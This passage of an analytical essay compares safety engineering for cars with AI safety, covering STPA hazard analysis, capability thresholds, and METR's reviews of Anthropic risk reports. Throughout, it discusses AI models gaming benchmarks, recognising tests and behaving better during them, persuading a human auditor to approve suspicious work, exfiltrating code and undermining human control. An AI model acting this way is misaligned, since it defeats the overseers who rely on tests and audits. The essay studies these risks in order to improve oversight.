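Prevention also applies to advanced AI. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. This is the kind of "upstream" precaution Kuipers wanted cars to take. It limits the harm a model can do without requiring anyone to decide how the model should weigh one harm against another.

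Philosophers who proposed rules for crashes seldom explained how anyone would check that a car followed them. AI companies now write long descriptions of how their models should behave, and checking that the models follow them is just as hard. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game those benchmarks. A model trained that way can score well without following the rules anywhere else.

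The ethicists' thought experiments also left out the company that makes the machine. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading AI company to underinvest in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. This is one former employee's judgement, but the incentive resembles the one that led Uber to put a single operator in each car, a decision that a better rule for choosing between victims would not have changed.

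### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and real failures

AI alignment researchers, who form a third community, also paid little attention to the organisation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), the paper from which Salay and colleagues took their example of a car that exploits its own sensors, sets out five research problems. It defines an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the problems with real cases:

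| Problem | Real case | What the definition left out |
|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration: avoid harm while a system is learning | The Uber and Tesla crashes | The companies were in effect testing on public roads, where failures were to be expected |
| Negative side effects: avoid harm that the designers did not intend | A lawsuit over customers' viewing records after Netflix's contest to improve its recommendations | A company may know about a harm and accept it because others bear it |
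| Scalable oversight: supervise a system when checking it is expensive | IBM's Watson cancer adviser, in which a Texas hospital invested $62 million | Developers without access to patient records trained the system on guidelines and journal articles instead |

Raji and Dobbe concluded that the Uber and Tesla crashes had more to do with how people used the safety features than with whether the features worked. Uber already had a way to check on its operators but rarely used it, and the Tesla driver could have interrupted Autopilot at any time. An AI researcher might instead describe Uber's distracted operator as a case of "absent supervision" and propose a better way to supervise.

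Raji and Dobbe overstate the case when they write that the NTSB gave Uber's inadequate safety culture as the official cause of the Tempe crash. The NTSB listed Uber's failings only as contributing factors. Software that predicted Herzberg's path correctly would also have prevented the crash. Raji and Dobbe chose their cases to fit the definitions, so the cases cannot show how often organisational failures matter more than technical ones. But the cases do show that a stop button is of little use if nobody is watching or if the company never checks whether anyone is.

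### Hazard analysis of AI models

Some researchers have tried to bring safety engineering to AI more directly. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people in the AI industry for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), asking how they managed social and ethical risks and what they thought of FMEA and STPA. The researchers concluded that these methods could give structure to a disjointed process but would be difficult to fit into the industry's fast pace. The interviews recorded first reactions, which are evidence that practitioners found the methods plausible, but not that the methods reduce harm.

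Rismani, Dobbe and Moon then applied STPA, the method that looks for unsafe commands and not only for broken parts, to three systems:

- a statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies
- a learning algorithm that decides how much insulin an artificial pancreas should give
- image generators that artists use to make storyboards for videos

STPA's four steps worked for all three cases, with some changes. The first was to define loss more widely. Besides death and injury, the lists of losses included privacy for the babies, comfort and autonomy for the diabetic patients, and creativity and diversity for the artists. An STPA analyst can therefore include harms that the ethicists cared about, although the method does not rank them. The second change was to treat the people who build and use the system as part of it, because developers control their data and design but have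 much less control over what a model learns.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to an imaginary company that uses an AI agent for research. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time.) The company does not know whether it can trust the agent, and wants to stop it from sending confidential code to outsiders. One command Mylius examined was an order to shut the agent down. Staff might fail to give the order during a theft, give it when there is no theft, give it too late, or keep the agent off longer than necessary.

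Mylius next asked why the staff might act too late. In one scenario, they detect a theft but let the agent finish an urgent project because the company is competing with others, and the security team lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. Every component works in this scenario. An earlier outline of a safety argument for the same set-up did not cover this cause, though it was not meant to be complete. Mylius found that AI companies' safety policies described workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way to search for hazards.

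The best evidence that STPA finds useful problems in large software systems comes from Google. Two engineers there spent five months, part-time, applying it to the reliability of an online service, and found defects. Fixing these would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That service was not an AI model, and Google's own engineers reported the result. Mylius worked from a published scenario and recommended that AI companies try the method on a real system. Nobody will know how much STPA adds until a company does so and compares the hazards STPA finds with those its staff had already listed.

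Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes the broadest case for the transfer. Dobbe was responding to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of risks by 96 experts, and argued that it treated safety mainly as a property of models. Safety engineers had learned from decades of software accidents to include the people and institutions around a system from the start. Dobbe trained as a control engineer, later worked at a research institute that studied the social effects of AI, and co-wrote two of the studies above. The transfer has thus relied heavily so far on a few people who know both fields, much as Roytburg and Miller found for AI safety and AI ethics.

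AI researchers also use the word "safety" to mean different things. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reclassified 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had counted as safety research. Under its narrower definition of safety, 27% concerned safety and 31% concerned reliability, which includes robustness and verification. Reliability research is closer to functional safety engineering, so engineers may find more in common with AI researchers than the word "safety" suggests.

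### Human fallback and changes after release

Neither community gave enough thought to whether the human driver would stay attentive. Engineers assumed an attentive driver to justify lower risk ratings, while ethicists often left the driver out. The same problem arises when a company asks a person to approve an AI agent's actions. Someone who has approved 200 harmless commands will probably read the next one less carefully, much as Uber's operator stopped watching the road.

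An agent can also influence the person who is supposed to check it. In another of Mylius's scenarios, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve suspicious work. Road conditions cannot persuade a driver in this way. Mylius traced the problem to the auditor's susceptibility and a communication channel that exposed the auditor to the agent's arguments. A company could close the channel, rotate its auditors or have a second person check their decisions.

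Sometimes the human has less authority than the design suggests. The sepsis warning system is designed to leave the final decision to doctors. But Rismani and colleagues point out that if a hospital requires doctors to follow the alarms, the software in effect controls the doctors. An analyst who counted the doctors as a safeguard would then overestimate the system's safety.

Both fields also left out change after release. Carmakers already send new software to cars they have sold, and AI companies update their models often. AI companies can also give an unchanged model new tools, so that a model that could only suggest an email can now send it. Rismani and colleagues found that retraining, updates and wider use could outpace a system's safeguards. Conventional STPA does not usually consider this cause of harm because it assumes that a system's capabilities are fixed.

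A system can also become worse if it stays the same while practice in its field changes. Regulators approved a new cancer drug on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, and doctors then revised their guidelines for treating that disease. IBM's Watson did not change its recommendations on the basis of four cases, according to Raji and Dobbe. A safety argument therefore needs an expiry date or a list of events that would require a new argument.

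### Integrity levels and capability thresholds

AI companies have their own way to decide how much protection a system needs. In 2023, Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Other developers adopted similar policies. They generally make "if-then" commitments: if a model reaches a certain capability, the company will take certain precautions. These levels resemble the integrity levels in ISO 26262, but they grade something different:

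| | Automotive integrity level (ASIL) | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What gets the grade | A hazard of one vehicle function | A whole model |
| Basis | Severity, exposure and controllability | What the model is able to do |
| Typical demand | A more rigorous development process | Better security and safeguards |
| Who sets the scale | An international committee | Usually the developer |

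A capability threshold is closest to the severity scale, since it concerns how much harm a model could help cause. Starting with severity is reasonable when nobody knows how often a model will misbehave. If a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, its developer does not need to know how many users would ask. But that argument no longer holds once a model can help, and the developer then has to show that its safeguards are good enough.

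The thresholds are also less stable than an ASIL table, because an AI company can change its own thresholds when they become inconvenient, while a carmaker cannot change the table by itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. The third version of the company's policy dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin criticised this, and Anthropic's chief executive defended the changes as necessary flexibility. Developers do need some flexibility to correct thresholds that turn out to measure the wrong thing.

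A model can cross a warning threshold while the risk is still low. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible, because an early warning should come before the danger. But they do not establish how much extra protection the warning should trigger, whereas an ASIL specifies the required protection in detail.

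### Judging a safety argument

Researchers began to propose safety cases for frontier models in 2024. Anthropic's reports on its own models come close to being such cases. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined an early one, in which the company argued that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was very low but not negligible. The August 2026 report goes further and builds its argument about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, from eight claims. In simplified form, they are:

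1. The models probably do not have strong abilities that they hide.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is unlikely to do much harm.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
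6. They would be somewhat likely to prevent one from misalignment that affects everything.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen.
8. The risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected the risk if it had been higher.

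Safety engineers would recognise this distinction between a conclusion and the argument for it. A bridge may be safe even if the engineer's calculations are wrong, but nobody should use them for a longer bridge. If limited capability is the main reason for the low risk, the August argument will not apply to a much more capable model.

For the third claim, Anthropic supports its conclusion of "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, each of which it describes as making the danger only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they fail independently. Suppose two tests each miss a misaligned model 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time. If both miss it for the same reason, because the model detects that it is being tested, both will miss it 10% of the time. Treating the tests as independent in that case would be the same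 mistake as counting two brake controllers that run the same faulty program as independent protection. Anthropic does list as a limitation that its models may detect tests more often than it believes.

METR's earlier reviews raised related concerns. METR (2026) criticised part of the reasoning in a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that tests are weaker evidence if a model notices them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 version of the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

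The reviewers also depended on the company they were reviewing. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore could not check much of the basis for METR's opinion. Carmakers also keep their hazard analyses confidential, but their assessors can at least compare those analyses with a public standard.

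### Trolley problems for language models

The dilemma framing has returned in tests of language models. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) gave four models written versions of the Moral Machine's dilemmas. Like the human players, the models generally preferred to save humans over pets and more people over fewer, but their preferences were often more extreme. Ahmad and Takemoto extended the test to about 50 models in 2025. Among openly released models, larger ones tended to give answers closer to people's, but newer versions did not consistently do so. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin and colleagues tested 19 models in more than 100 languages and found that the models' agreement with people varied considerably by language.

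The last result is useful, because a model that gives different moral advice in Hindi and in French treats its users unequally. The comparison with human answers is harder to interpret. Suppose 75% of players save the younger group, as in the original game. A model that always saves the younger group will agree with a randomly chosen player 75% of the time. A model that saves the younger group 75% of the time matches the split among players, but it will agree with a random player only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Researchers have to decide which they mean by "aligned" before they can rank models.

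These tests also share the game's main flaw of forcing a choice of victim. Bigman and Gray found that most people wanted a car to ignore gender when they could say so, and a model taking these tests can't give that answer either. A model's training data may also include writing about the Moral Machine, so its answers may partly reproduce the published results.

More importantly, describing a choice is different from making one. In the incidents of 2026, the models did not have to choose between two groups of victims. A more relevant test would give an agent a task and some ambiguous signs that the systems it is working on are real, then record whether it stops and asks. Developers could vary the strength of the signs to measure how much evidence the agent needs before it stops. Unlike trolley cases, this test would cover uncertainty and prevention.

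### Where the comparison with cars fails

A developer can restrict a driverless taxi to a district and weather in which it is safe enough. General-purpose models have no comparable limit, so Rismani and colleagues analysed one use of an image generator at a time, such as making and publishing a storyboard. Within that use, they could identify who controlled the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish. This works for a company that builds a product for one purpose, but the developer of the underlying model would have to repeat the analysis for every use, including uses nobody has thought of.

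There are also no exposure statistics like those of the German carmakers. After its first search of about 141,000 test transcripts missed one of the four incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds, flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found no further cases as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, while the AISI test produced harmful actions in one run out of five. Neither rate predicts how often an agent will do harm in ordinary use, because agents probably had no opportunity for such an incident in most of the transcripts and had an unusually good one in the AISI test.

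Developers have one advantage over carmakers. They can run the same model through the same situation thousands of times at little cost, whereas nobody can repeat the Tempe crash with slight variations except in simulation. By Goodall's reasoning about test miles, 300 independent runs without a failure would give 99% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. However, this advantage depends on the model behaving in tests as it does elsewhere. If the model recognises the tests and behaves better in them, even 300,000 runs would provide little evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

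An ordinary component, such as a brake controller, does not behave differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, but people had programmed them to. An AI model could develop this behaviour in training without anyone intending it. Assessors can borrow from security engineering and assume that the system may work against them. They must then judge whether it could defeat their safeguards, which fault trees based on random failures do not cover.

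Misuse creates a similar difficulty. An attacker who finds a rare wording that gets past a model's safeguards can use it repeatedly and share it with others. A low exposure class would then mean little, because the attacker decides how often the situation occurs.

Because of these differences, some people doubt that AI companies can yet use safety engineering in full. According to Mylius, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that justify high confidence, because adequate security and protection against scheming models are so difficult to achieve. Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Safety engineers faced a milder version of this problem with software. They could not measure its failure rates either,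 but they had decades of experience with similar systems.

Mylius answers the related objection that STPA is subjective by arguing that expert judgement may be the best available method when data is scarce and the possible harm is severe. This is a good answer when the goal is to find hazards. For example, an AI company can use STPA to discover that its security team lacks the authority to shut down an agent, and can fix this without knowing any failure rate. Cotra's objection is stronger when a company must decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release a model, because STPA does not measure that risk.
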